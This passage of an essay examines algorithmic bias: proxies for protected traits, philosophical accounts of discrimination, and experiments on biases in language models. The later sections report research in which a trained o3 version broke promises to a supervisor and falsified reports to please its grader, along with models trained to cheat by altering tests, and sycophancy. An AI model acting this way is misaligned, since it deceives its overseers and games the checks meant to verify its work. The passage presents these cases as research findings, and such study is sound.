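Suppose the programmer decides it is unfair to judge people by age and deletes the ages. The records still show how many years ago each person left school, and everyone left at 18. The 67-year-old woman's value is now 49, and her nearest neighbours' values are 48, 50, 52, 44 and 56. These are the same five people at the same distances, so she again loses by four votes to one.

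Most proxies are less exact. A postcode is only a rough proxy for race, and trust in Fox News is only a rough proxy for age. But training favours whatever best predicts the label, so if engineers remove a sensitive feature that helps predict it, the model will rely on the next best predictor. If they remove that too, it will rely on another. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, emphasises that the system has no motives, so this doesn't happen because it wants to discriminate.

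Removing the proxies too can make a model less accurate. The rule about the over-50s classifies eight of the nine people on record correctly. Without ages or proxies for them, the program can do no better than class everyone as good, which is correct for five.

Johnson gives the example of a philosophy department that anonymises job applications and decides by number of publications. According to research she cites, women make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty but write only 14 to 16 per cent of the papers in philosophy journals. Counting publications will therefore disadvantage women, even if nobody on the committee knows which applicants are women. If the committee ignores publications, it gives up what looks like a reasonable guide to who will succeed. Johnson adds that the usual measures of academic success, such as tenure standards, may themselves reflect past inequality, so some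 of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from using those measures.

This loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* reports that removing gendered language from clinical notes reduced gender bias in models that classify patients, without making the models less accurate. We would expect this if the gendered words added no information about a patient's illness beyond what the rest of the notes contained. The problem is harder in Johnson's example of the philosophers, because publications do seem to contain information that the committee wants.

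She suggests adding examples that break the pattern, as the three skilled people in their sixties did. For a program that judges who looks presidential, this would mean including more women and people of colour among the past candidates. But she admits that telling a society to overcome its bias by electing more women isn't much use when that bias is partly why it hasn't elected them. She concludes that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution.

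The programmer could try to avoid proxies by giving people a short practical test of the skill itself, which the 68-year-old would pass. But if old people fail it more often, the results will correlate with age, and someone could object that the test is a proxy too. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes the same difficulty with race. A programmer who wants to remove every racial proxy has to know what counts as one, and this is far from obvious.

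### What makes a feature a proxy

Johnson returned to this question in *The hard proxy problem* (2025). Besides the practical problem of how to stop a model from using proxies, there is the hard problem of what makes a feature a proxy for a group, so that a decision based on the feature is in some sense about the group.

A feature is a proxy for a trait, on the simplest definition, if the two are correlated. This makes the practical test a proxy for age, and almost every useful feature a proxy for something. Hellman discusses a narrower definition by the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected trait. Suppose the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information, and an insurer's model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a certain genetic disease.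 If the insurer already knew who carried the gene, knowing who belonged to the group would not improve its predictions of who is likely to claim, so membership is a proxy for the gene. The practical test is not a proxy for age by this definition, because it distinguishes skilled from unskilled people of the same age.

Hellman thinks Prince and Schwarcz's account of proxies fails for postcodes. A bank's model that predicts repayment from postcodes may exclude many black and Latino borrowers without any information about their race. But postcodes also reflect wealth and income, so they would help predict repayment even among borrowers of the same race. The account therefore implies that postcodes are not a proxy for race, although they are most people's first example of one.

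Hellman finds a second answer, based on intention, in American constitutional law. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state civil service jobs, at a time when 97.7 per cent of veterans were men. The Court held that the law would count as treating people differently by sex only if the legislature had chosen the preference because of its effect on women, and not merely in spite of it. By this test, hardly any learned model uses proxies, because a model has no intentions and would use a proxy only if a person had directed it to. Neither the postcodes nor the Facebook group would count as proxies.

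A third answer is that a postcode is a proxy for race if past discrimination explains why the two correlate. This gives the expected result for postcodes but not for the Facebook group, since people with a genetic disease would probably seek each other's company even in a perfectly just society.

Johnson's theory belongs to this historical family. The subtitle of her 2025 paper, *proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional*, plays on two senses of the word. In ordinary English "intentional" means "on purpose", but philosophers also use it to mean "about something", as a map is about a town. Johnson holds that a proxy can be about a group without anyone having meant it to be. In a talk announced by YFile, York University's news site, she argued that proxies represent sensitive features only when they depend on discriminatory practices against marginalised groups. She rejected both explanations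 that appeal to intentions and those that reduce proxy use to correlation.

This relies on the view that what something represents can depend on its history and surroundings as well as its internal makeup. A photograph of an identical twin shows the twin who stood in front of the camera, even if it looks just as much like the other. Similarly, two models could contain exactly the same numbers, but only one might be using postcodes as a proxy for race, because discrimination determined where people live only in that model's country.

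Johnson's theory doesn't require the proxy to correlate with the group today. Suppose officials once refused to invest in a district because its residents were black, and it has been poor ever since. Today it has the same racial mix as the rest of the city. A model that refuses loans there doesn't refuse black applicants more often than white ones. But past discrimination still explains why it refuses these particular people, so on Johnson's theory the district can still be a proxy for race. The theory identifies something unjust about these refusals that comparing refusal rates would miss. Even so, it would be strange to tell a white resident that the bank had turned her down on the basis of race.

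Hellman also objects to how Johnson supports the theory. Johnson tests definitions on examples. When a case feels morally dubious, she takes this as a sign that the feature has a meaningful connection with the group. Hellman replies that such feelings may instead be about whether the feature *ought* to be treated like the protected trait. If so, Johnson's examples support a moral theory of proxies, though she set out to give a descriptive one. The objection seems fair, but it leaves open whether a descriptive theory could be supported in another way.

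### Hellman's moral question

Hellman thinks people use the word "proxy" in all the ways these accounts describe, and that nothing about the word determines which account is correct. She proposes asking when we should treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected trait. Calling a feature a proxy in this sense doesn't by itself make its use wrong, because using the trait itself is occasionally justified.

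Whether something counts as a proxy depends on what the concept is for. If Sarah can't attend her club's meeting and appoints Paul to vote for her, he is her proxy however little they have in common. If the club's president picks someone to vote in her place, that person may count as a proxy under the rules, but he doesn't stand in for Sarah in the way voting requires. Hellman argues that to decide what counts as a proxy in discrimination, we first need to know what discrimination is and why some traits are protected.

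She contrasts two views of what discrimination is. Jack, for example, is choosing whether to hire Jane, who is white, or Jamal, who is black. He sincerely rejects race as a consideration, but unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified because of his race, and hires Jane. On the reasons view, Jack doesn't discriminate by race, because he didn't take Jamal's race as a reason. On the causes view he does, because Jamal's race caused the lower assessment. If the reasons view is correct, learned models will almost never use proxies in Hellman's sense, since they take nothing as a reason. She leaves open whether some computations are similar enough to acting for a reason to count as doing so. If the causes view is correct, models can use proxies in this sense without taking anything as a reason.

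Hellman accepts the causes view. She also thinks that race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds is likely to demean them, whereas sorting them by the first letter of their surname is not. She therefore counts a feature as a proxy if the protected trait is among its causes and using the feature sends a message similar to using the trait itself. She considers a system that marks down job applicants from Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. People know Wellesley as a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. She does not regard a university's preference for applicants whose parents have no degree as a proxy for race, even if the university adopts it to admit more black and Latino students. Postcodes are a more borderline case for her, because people associate refusing loans by district with racism.

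This works well for features with a public reputation, but learned models often use features without one. Suppose a model excludes women by combining forty details, such as typing speed and time of application, and nobody has noticed. The model may exclude women more thoroughly than a rule against Wellesley graduates would, but it is hard to see what message it sends while nobody knows what the combination does.

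### A perfect proxy for race

In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas (2020) consider an extreme version of this problem in criminal sentencing. They define a perfect proxy for race as a combination of other factors that fully captures the correlation between race and recorded reoffending. If engineers added race to a model that already had such a proxy, no one's risk classification would change. The proxy makes race redundant for predicting recorded reoffending, even if no one's race can be inferred from it. In the nine-person example, years since leaving school is a perfect proxy for age.

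Davies and Douglas compare a tool that uses a perfect proxy for race with one that uses race openly and with a traditional tool that captures race imperfectly through a short list of factors. Each person gets the same classification from the first two. If using race openly would lead to harsher sentences for too many black offenders, using the perfect proxy would do so to the same extent. The effects of these two tools can differ only where they depend on what people know or believe, as humiliation does.

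A tool with an imperfect proxy for race can predict a larger gap between groups than a tool with a perfect one. Suppose that poverty raises a group's reoffending rate by 10 percentage points and close families lower it by 6, so that the real gap between this group and others is 4 points. A traditional tool that measures poverty but not family ties would predict a gap of 10 points. A tool that used a perfect proxy for race, or race itself, would predict a gap of 4.

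Davies and Douglas find that some familiar objections to racial profiling don't distinguish the three tools very well. One objection is that people can't control their race, but tools that leave race out often use age or a parent's crimes, which people can't control either. Another is that profiling doesn't treat people as individuals. A learned model may do better here than a traditional tool, because it can use many more details.

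Davies and Douglas think disrespect makes a clearer difference, and illustrate this with two imaginary towns. The people of Springfield hate everyone from Shelbyville. Residents of the two towns never visit each other, so nobody knows that everyone in Springfield is white and everyone in Shelbyville is black. Then Bart goes to Shelbyville, discovers this, and learns that racism drove the black families out of Springfield several generations ago. He spreads the news at home. According to Davies and Douglas, someone who now says he wants nothing to do with people from Shelbyville is expressing racial disrespect, even if he is one of the few who haven't heard the news. The change is much less clear if Springfield is 55 per cent white and Shelbyville 55 per cent black.

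Similarly, once people know that a sentencing tool contains a perfect proxy for an oppressed race, continuing to use it without trying to reduce the harm could be as disrespectful as using race openly. By the same reasoning, the company's use of the forty details might come to express contempt for women if it continued after people learned what the details did.

Unlike a sentencing tool, the people of Springfield hate their neighbours from the start, which weakens the analogy. Davies and Douglas can reply that the disrespect lies in how officials use the tool. They say that algorithms are not agents, and that by calling a tool discriminatory they mean its features would make using it discriminatory. So on their view, a system without motives can make its users' conduct discriminatory without discriminating itself.

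If this is right, removing race from a model may not make using it any less wrong. Some tools use race to correct their own errors, as a college might use applicants' region to correct an unfair entrance test. It also becomes harder to object that these tools discriminate by race, because the uncorrected version may be wrong in a similar way and to a similar degree.

### Dr R's test scores

Dr R rejected Mary because of her test score and took care not to learn her sex. He is a good test case for these accounts because he seems to have done everything possible to avoid bias. Suppose that women score lower than men on average, and that the scores help to predict success within each sex.

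| Account | Are the scores a proxy for sex? | Can a model without motives use proxies? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Yes | Yes |
| Prince and Schwarcz | No, because they also predict success among women alone | Yes |
| Intention | No, because Dr R did not choose them to exclude women | Only if a person directs it to |
| Johnson | Yes, if discrimination explains women's lower scores | Yes |
| Hellman | Probably not, because rejecting low scores does not demean women as rejecting Wellesley graduates does | Yes |

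To put numbers on Johnson's example of unequal access to test preparation, suppose a course adds 30 points to anyone's score without teaching any mathematics. Half of the men take it, but only a fifth of the women do. Among equally able applicants, women then score 9 points lower than men on average. On Kelly's account, Dr R's method is biased against women as a measure of ability, whether or not the scores are "about" sex.

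Someone could answer that the method is biased against people who didn't take the course rather than against women, since a man without it loses the same 30 points as Mary. Under Johnson's theory, which description is right depends on why so few women take the course. The low scores result from discrimination against women if schools steer girls away from the course, but not if it runs only in one city and, by chance, mostly men apply from there.

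The scores are not a perfect proxy in the sense of Davies and Douglas, because knowing applicants' sex would improve Dr R's predictions, as knowing their region improved the college's. (Knowing who took the course would help even more.)

The case is different if boys get better mathematics teaching and the scores accurately show who knows more. According to an abstract from the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), a procedure that accurately identifies merit will reflect any injustice in how merit is distributed, and may make that injustice worse. This concern grows as the procedure becomes more accurate. It seems a better criticism of Dr R here than saying he secretly decides by sex, because it explains what is troubling about his method without claiming that he made an error or that the scores are secretly about something else.

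If the university replaced Dr R with a program that applied the same cut-off, none of the answers in the table would need to change. But the answer under the intention account would then depend on why the university had chosen the scores, because the program would have no purpose of its own.

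## Whether language models show anything like motivated bias

A program that applies Dr R's cut-off has no stake in who gets a place. Language models are harder to judge, because their output includes promises, talk about goals and defences of their answers, and some of them show biases that would look self-interested in a person. But a model can also learn a bias from people who had motives, as the roofing model did from the judge. To test for motivated bias in people, Kunda recommends changing what is at stake while keeping the evidence fixed. A few experiments on language models come close to this.

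### Associations learned from text

The 2017 study by Caliskan and colleagues that linked women's names with family used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, often about 300. Training gives two words similar lists if they tend to occur among the same other words. Researchers compare two lists by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

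Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the study, adapted a method from psychology called the Implicit Association Test. People sort words with two keys while a computer times them. They are much faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when flowers share one with unpleasant words. For embeddings, the researchers used cosines in place of reaction times:

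association of a word = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

effect size = (average association of flowers − average association of insects) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, covers the associations of all the flowers and insects together. Suppose two flowers have associations of 0.2 and 0.1, and two insects have 0 and −0.1. The averages are 0.15 and −0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.11, and the effect size is about 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.

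The real embeddings gave effect sizes of 1.50 for flowers and insects, 1.41 for white American names being more "pleasant" than black ones, and 1.81 for men's names going with careers and women's with family. People show all three associations too, but their effect sizes can't be compared with these, because the embedding test measures variation between words and not between people.

The same embeddings also reflected plain facts. For 50 occupations, the link between the job's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in the job. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concluded that "bias is the regularities discovered". They also suggested that before anyone explains a person's prejudice by hostility, they should check whether exposure to ordinary language would have been enough to produce it. (The published version, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics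 derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, dropped "necessarily" from the title.)

### Chatbots that reject stereotypes and still use them

Chatbots receive further training that discourages openly prejudiced answers, and it seems to work on direct questions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, asked GPT-4 questions about social groups that left out the information needed to answer. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

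Bai and colleagues then tested eight models indirectly. One prompt listed school subjects and asked for "boy" or "girl" next to each. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to each sex. Five of the girls' subjects were arts and five of the boys' were sciences. The score is the sum of these two shares minus 1, so this reply scored 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Random answers would average about 0. When the choice was between "black" and "white", GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

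In a second test, the models made decisions. GPT-4, for example, wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Over more than 33,000 prompts, the models on average showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in each test. In GPT-4, the odds of a stereotypical decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score. If the decisions were evenly split at a score of 0, about 73 per cent would be stereotypical at a score of 1.

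GPT-4 therefore resembles Ms O, who says she believes in equality but marks Mary down, though the resemblance is limited. The prompts force a choice where nothing favours either answer, so even a weak association can decide it. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 was less biased, recommending science to women 91 per cent of the time and the humanities 100 per cent. GPT-4 also wrote the profiles, so they may already have contained part of the stereotype. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the models' scores directly with people's, and say that an indirect test cannot show whether a bias is conscious.

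None of these tests varied what the model stood to gain or lose, and it is hard to see what GPT-4 could gain from Ben running a workshop. The associations in its training text are enough to explain the results.

### Advice that leans towards "no"

Models also show biases unrelated to social groups, and some are stronger than people's. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good. In their first study, they compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but also more inclined to endorse inaction.

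A second study, with 490 people, found the same omission bias and also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose one person asks whether a doctor should stop a treatment, and another asks whether the doctor should continue it. A model that answers "no" to both has told the first person that the doctor should continue and the second that the doctor should stop. Cheung and colleagues did not find this bias in people or in GPT-4o. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases persisted in more everyday dilemmas, where people showed neither.

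The bias toward answering "no" is good evidence against a motive. A model that wanted a patient's treatment to continue would answer "no" when asked whether to stop it and "yes" when asked whether to continue it. A preference about the patient can't explain answering "no" to both questions, but a habit of producing the word "no" can. Omission bias is less clear, because either a wish to avoid blame or training on a lot of cautious text could produce it.

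Such results can also depend on trivial features of the test. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models did not hold up. This finding is a reason for caution about exact figures, but it also supports the view that many of these biases come from learned patterns of word use.

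### Copying a preference when it costs something

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, offer the simplest explanation of such habits, which is that models learn to predict words and so tend to reproduce the most common patterns in text. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how far models copy these patterns and whether they stop when copying leads to worse results.

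Researchers told GPT-4o and a Chinese model, Qwen, about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They also told the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a lottery, which pays 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chance, and a sure amount of one currency. The lottery is always worth 10, so taking a sure 10 in the popular currency costs nothing, while taking a sure 8 costs 2 and a sure 5 costs 5.

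Both models favoured sure amounts in the popular currency, and this preference weakened as the cost rose. An agent with something to lose might behave this way, but so would a program that gave some weight to popularity and some to the amount, because the cost was part of the evidence about which option was better. A test of motive would have to keep the options the same while changing what the model stood to gain.

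In a second study, the models were told only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, a choice anyone would make if they valued the two currencies equally. The models still favoured Tenits. They had apparently responded to the word "prefer" and to which currency came first, rather than to what the choices implied.

The last study tested loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave each model the abstract of one of three reviews of research on people. The reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models then accepted or rejected gambles, and those given a higher estimate showed more loss aversion, even though the abstracts described it as a bias. The researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but their prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract,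 which could reasonably be interpreted as a request to answer as the people in the research would.

### Prejudice against invented groups

Language models can develop biases that they did not copy from text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of artificial groups that did not differ in any way. No text could have contained stereotypes about these groups, yet the models began to reserve certain tasks for certain groups. Their assignments were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models did worse.

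This happened because the models explored too little. Suppose members of two groups both succeed at a job 80 per cent of the time. A simple program tries one member of each group and from then on always picks the group with the better average. In 32 per cent of runs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), one group succeeds on its first try and the other fails. The failing group's average is then zero, and the other group's average can never fall that low because it includes a success, so the program never tries the failing group again.

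Wu and colleagues tried several remedies. Most had little effect, but explicitly rewarding the models for exploring reduced the division of tasks. Only the incentive had changed, so this is closer to a changed-stake test than anything in the studies of copying. The result shows that the bias depended on how the model pursued its task, but not that the model wanted one group to fail, since the simple program would also change its choices if someone gave it a bonus for trying neglected groups.

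### Favouring a model's own text, its user or its party

Some biases do seem to favour a side that the model is connected to. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked models to choose between comparable items, such as products or academic papers, one described by a language model and the other by a person. The models chose the item described by a language model more often than people did. People's choices serve as a baseline because the machine-written descriptions might simply be more persuasive.

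Laurito and colleagues varied the prose describing items for sale and found that language models tended to favour the machine-written descriptions. In a person this would look like loyalty to one's own kind, but a model may just respond well to prose that resembles its own, and the experiment leaves both explanations open. To separate them, an experimenter could keep both descriptions fixed and change who profits from the sale. A model biased toward other AI systems should choose the machine's description less often when told that all the money goes to a human seller, whereas a preference for the style alone would leave its choices unchanged.

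Agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, raises the same problem. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan might be trying to please the user, or might have learned that praise usually follows a plan. Training on human ratings could encourage either, since raters may score agreement highly. One could show the chatbot the same plan twice, saying first that the user hopes for praise and then that the user is looking for reasons to drop the idea. If the verdict changes, the chatbot is responding to the user's wishes, though this alone wouldn't show that it has a wish of its own.

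Assigned identities are even harder to interpret. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences, such as those beginning with "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, favoured the group called "we" and disparaged others, as did some of the models with further training. In the 2023 preprint of the same paper, the researchers also trained models on American partisans' tweets, and the models took on the biases in those tweets. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) reports that giving a model a political or gender identity can worsen or reduce an existing bias.

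These experiments measure what models write about groups, not how they weigh evidence. To test the latter, one could give a model a Republican identity and ask it to judge a study's methods, with the result favouring Republicans in one version and Democrats in the other. People often judge the same methods more harshly when they dislike the result, and the model might too. But its training text includes many partisans finding fault with unwelcome studies, so it could do this simply by writing what a partisan would write. Any similar test on a model trained on human text has this problem, because changing the stake in the prompt also changes which text is likely to come next.

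### What the grader wants

The experiment that comes closest to avoiding this problem concerns models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often a program, such as one that runs tests on the model's code. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims to help them and a model that aims only for the score will behave identically.

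Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changed too.

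Simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt has a drawback, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript GPT-5.5 did exactly that, and wrote its code the way users were supposed to like it. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader liked double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leaders liked single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party preferred but avoided showing a model acting on it, so there was little behaviour to copy. The measure is

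gap = rate of double quotes in the first copy − rate in the second

and it is positive if the model sides with the grader. The conflict between the two parties is essential. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others must want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the developers and users respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other tests, however, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training of that model, which had learned its role less well than the other two.

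They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or fictional European laws. The increase was large on some tests and uncertain on others. The versions' choices differed little when the conflict was between two other parties.

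A further experiment concerned honesty rather than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then received a programming task that it could complete only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
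| Late | 87% | 9% |

The invented documents gave OpenAI's leaders the opposite preference in each case, so the late version mostly lied when its developers supposedly wanted honesty and mostly kept its word when they supposedly wanted the task done. This means it had not just become less honest during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

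### How close this is to the judge

The change is much like telling the judge about the insurer. The promise, the tool and the task were the same for both copies of o3, and only their beliefs about what would earn a high score differed. Such a change would not affect the roofing model, but the late version of o3 responded strongly.

Other explanations are possible. If a later version simply absorbed documents better, the conflicts that did not involve the grader should have grown as well. More persuasive documents about one party could explain a gap, but not why it widened between versions. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on how the tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and that training on false documents may have had other effects on the models.

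Results on two other models support these findings. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained both on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the tests. The training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, so the same kind of training can have very different effects.

The experiment also differs from the judge's case in that she comes to believe her cousin's firm does good work, while o3 did not have to believe anything false to break a promise. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders condemned broken promises. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and mark an unfinished task as a failure, so it made the promise and broke it. That is closer to a judge who knowingly takes a bribe than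 to one who deceives herself. To look for something like self-deception, researchers could teach one copy of a model that the grader rewards confidence and another that it rewards accuracy, then ask each how likely its code is to work. If the first copy also overlooked more bugs when nobody was going to score its answer, its reward-seeking would have affected its judgement as well as its report.

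Even so, the result weakens one argument for the motive view's treatment of machines, which is that a model wants nothing because it is only numbers fitted to data. The early and late versions of o3 are both only numbers, yet further fitting made the late version much more responsive to what it believed would be rewarded. Whether that amounts to wanting depends on what it takes to have a goal.

### Three accounts of having a goal

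The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. A chess program wants to protect its queen in this sense, because people can predict its moves well by assuming that it does. Late o3 wants a high score in the same sense, at least on these tests, because people can predict when it will keep its promises by assuming that it wants one.

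The intentional stance does not attribute goals to just anything, and it gives no reason to credit the roofing model with a wish. Supposing that the model wants the cousin's firm to win predicts many of its scores, but also wrongly predicts that it will favour the cousin's second firm and lose interest once an insurer pays. Supposing that it reproduces the pattern in old rulings correctly predicts those scores and what the model does in the other two cases.

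Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a mathematical version of this idea, which measures how well we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a given goal. In their example, a mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze seems to want cheese. But if the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't care. It is also unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

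The second problem applies to o3 too. o3 might seek a high score for its own sake or to avoid having its developers modify it, and the definition that Højmark and colleagues use deliberately doesn't distinguish these motives. But the conclusion seems too strong. One can be unsure exactly what the mouse wants and still show that it follows the cheese and not the light. The contrast between grader and developers allows a similar test for o3. A more serious worry is that a prediction that works on programming tests may fail in a very different setting, and the intentional stance doesn't explain why it should continue to work there.

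On another reading, a language model has no goals but plays characters who do. It has learned to continue text as many different authors would, so it can write as a partisan or a miser, as an actor can play Iago without hating Othello. This fits the models that took on the biases of partisan tweets. It could also fit o3, because people have written a great deal about AI systems that cheat their graders, and training may have made that character more frequent. If so, o3's preference for the grader should weaken when the context no longer suggests the character. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. However, an actor stops playing Iago when the play ends. If a model plays the same character in every programming task, and that character determines what the model does, it may make little sense to ask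 what the model itself wants apart from the character.

On the third account, a goal must be an internal state that researchers can find and that changes the system's behaviour when they alter it. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal signals that distinguished tasks where cheating was easy from tasks where it was hard. When they pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This shows that the representation affects behaviour, but not that it is a goal, because agents with different goals can track the same thing, as a burglar and a night watchman both keep track of an alarm. Rajcic and Søgaard add that researchers looking for internal goals must also determine which goal a given state represents.

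### A classifier, a text predictor and a model trained by reward

Højmark and colleagues mention a program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays that had instead learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. It gave correct answers for the wrong reason, much as a biased judge might. But its only input is an image, so it cannot register that a diagnosis would benefit anyone. Neither the program nor MatGPT has a motive under any of the three accounts.

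A text predictor's output can depend on what someone stands to gain or lose, because people describe stakes in words. Suppose a university has a base model score Mary's file, and adds a note that a donor will withdraw his money if more women get in. Her score might fall. This would satisfy a simple version of the fixed-evidence test, but the model could have produced the lower score by predicting what a committee swayed by money would write. The experiments on copying and on assigned identities make that explanation likely. A text predictor can therefore imitate motivated bias, and evidence that it has a motive of its own would have to come from behaviour that the text doesn't explain.

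The late version of o3 provides some evidence of something like motivated bias. The invented documents gave it no example of a model breaking promises to please a grader, and its sensitivity to the grader grew as training rewarded it for high scores. On Dennett's account this is a goal. On the account that requires an internal state it may be one, though the o3 experiments changed the model's beliefs and did not look for the state that made it act on them. Someone who thinks that wanting requires feeling can still deny that o3 wants anything, since none of these experiments tested for feelings. But the judge's bias would shift with her stake whatever her affection for her cousin felt like, and a learned model can have a motive at least in the sense that its bias shifts with its stake.

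## What a missing motive changes for blame, law and correction

MatGPT has no stake in who studies mathematics, so Mary can't accuse it of wanting to keep her out. She may still want an apology, a remedy in court, or a repaired program that scores her file fairly.

### Resentment and concern

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that if someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent it far less. On his view, resentment is a response to the attitude that someone's conduct shows. Mary can therefore resent Mr T, but it would make no sense for her to resent MatGPT, which has no attitudes.

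People's reactions only partly fit this view. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told about 800 Americans about a company whose first-stage screener gave women lower ratings than men. Some read that the screener was a personnel specialist, and others that it was a self-learning algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 at the specialist's actions and 61 at the algorithm's. People also saw less prejudice in the algorithm, and this statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. In another study in the paper, participants were less likely to find the company legally liable if an algorithm had done the screening, though the company was responsible for its hiring either way.

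Still, 61 is a high level of outrage at something that supposedly can't be prejudiced. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) even found the opposite. In its four studies, with 1,252 participants, people thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than a person who did the same thing. This may be partly because of how the algorithm seems to work. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) found that members of legally protected groups react worse to a company if its algorithm seems to sort people the way humans do, for instance by using proxies. These findings don't settle whom Mary has good reason to resent.

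Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, draw on Strawson for their theory that fairness requires equal concern for each group. They argue that unequal concern shows in the thresholds a decision-maker uses. Suppose that wrongly admitting a weak student counts as a loss of 1 to a university, and wrongly rejecting a good one as a loss of r. If an applicant's chance of success is p, admitting her has an expected loss of 1 − p, and rejecting her has an expected loss of p × r. The university does better to admit her if p is above

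threshold = 1/(1 + r)

If both mistakes matter equally, r is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A university that cared half as much about wrongly rejecting women would have an r of 0.5 for them and a threshold of 0.67.

Mary's university applies a threshold of 0.5 to everyone, which looks like equal concern. Suppose an audit finds that MatGPT's scores for women are 0.1 too low. Mary's 0.41 should have been 0.51, which is enough for a place. If the university keeps its threshold after reading the audit, it knowingly requires a real chance of 0.6 from women and 0.5 from men. It would then be acting as if wrongly rejecting a good woman mattered only two-thirds as much as wrongly rejecting a good man. Mary would now have reason to resent the university, even though the model has not changed.

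The theory needs an addition to cover a university that never commissions an audit, because the university's thresholds stay equal and it can sincerely say it knew of no problem. People usually check the things they care about, so not checking may show a lack of concern.

### The maker, the user, the institution or nobody

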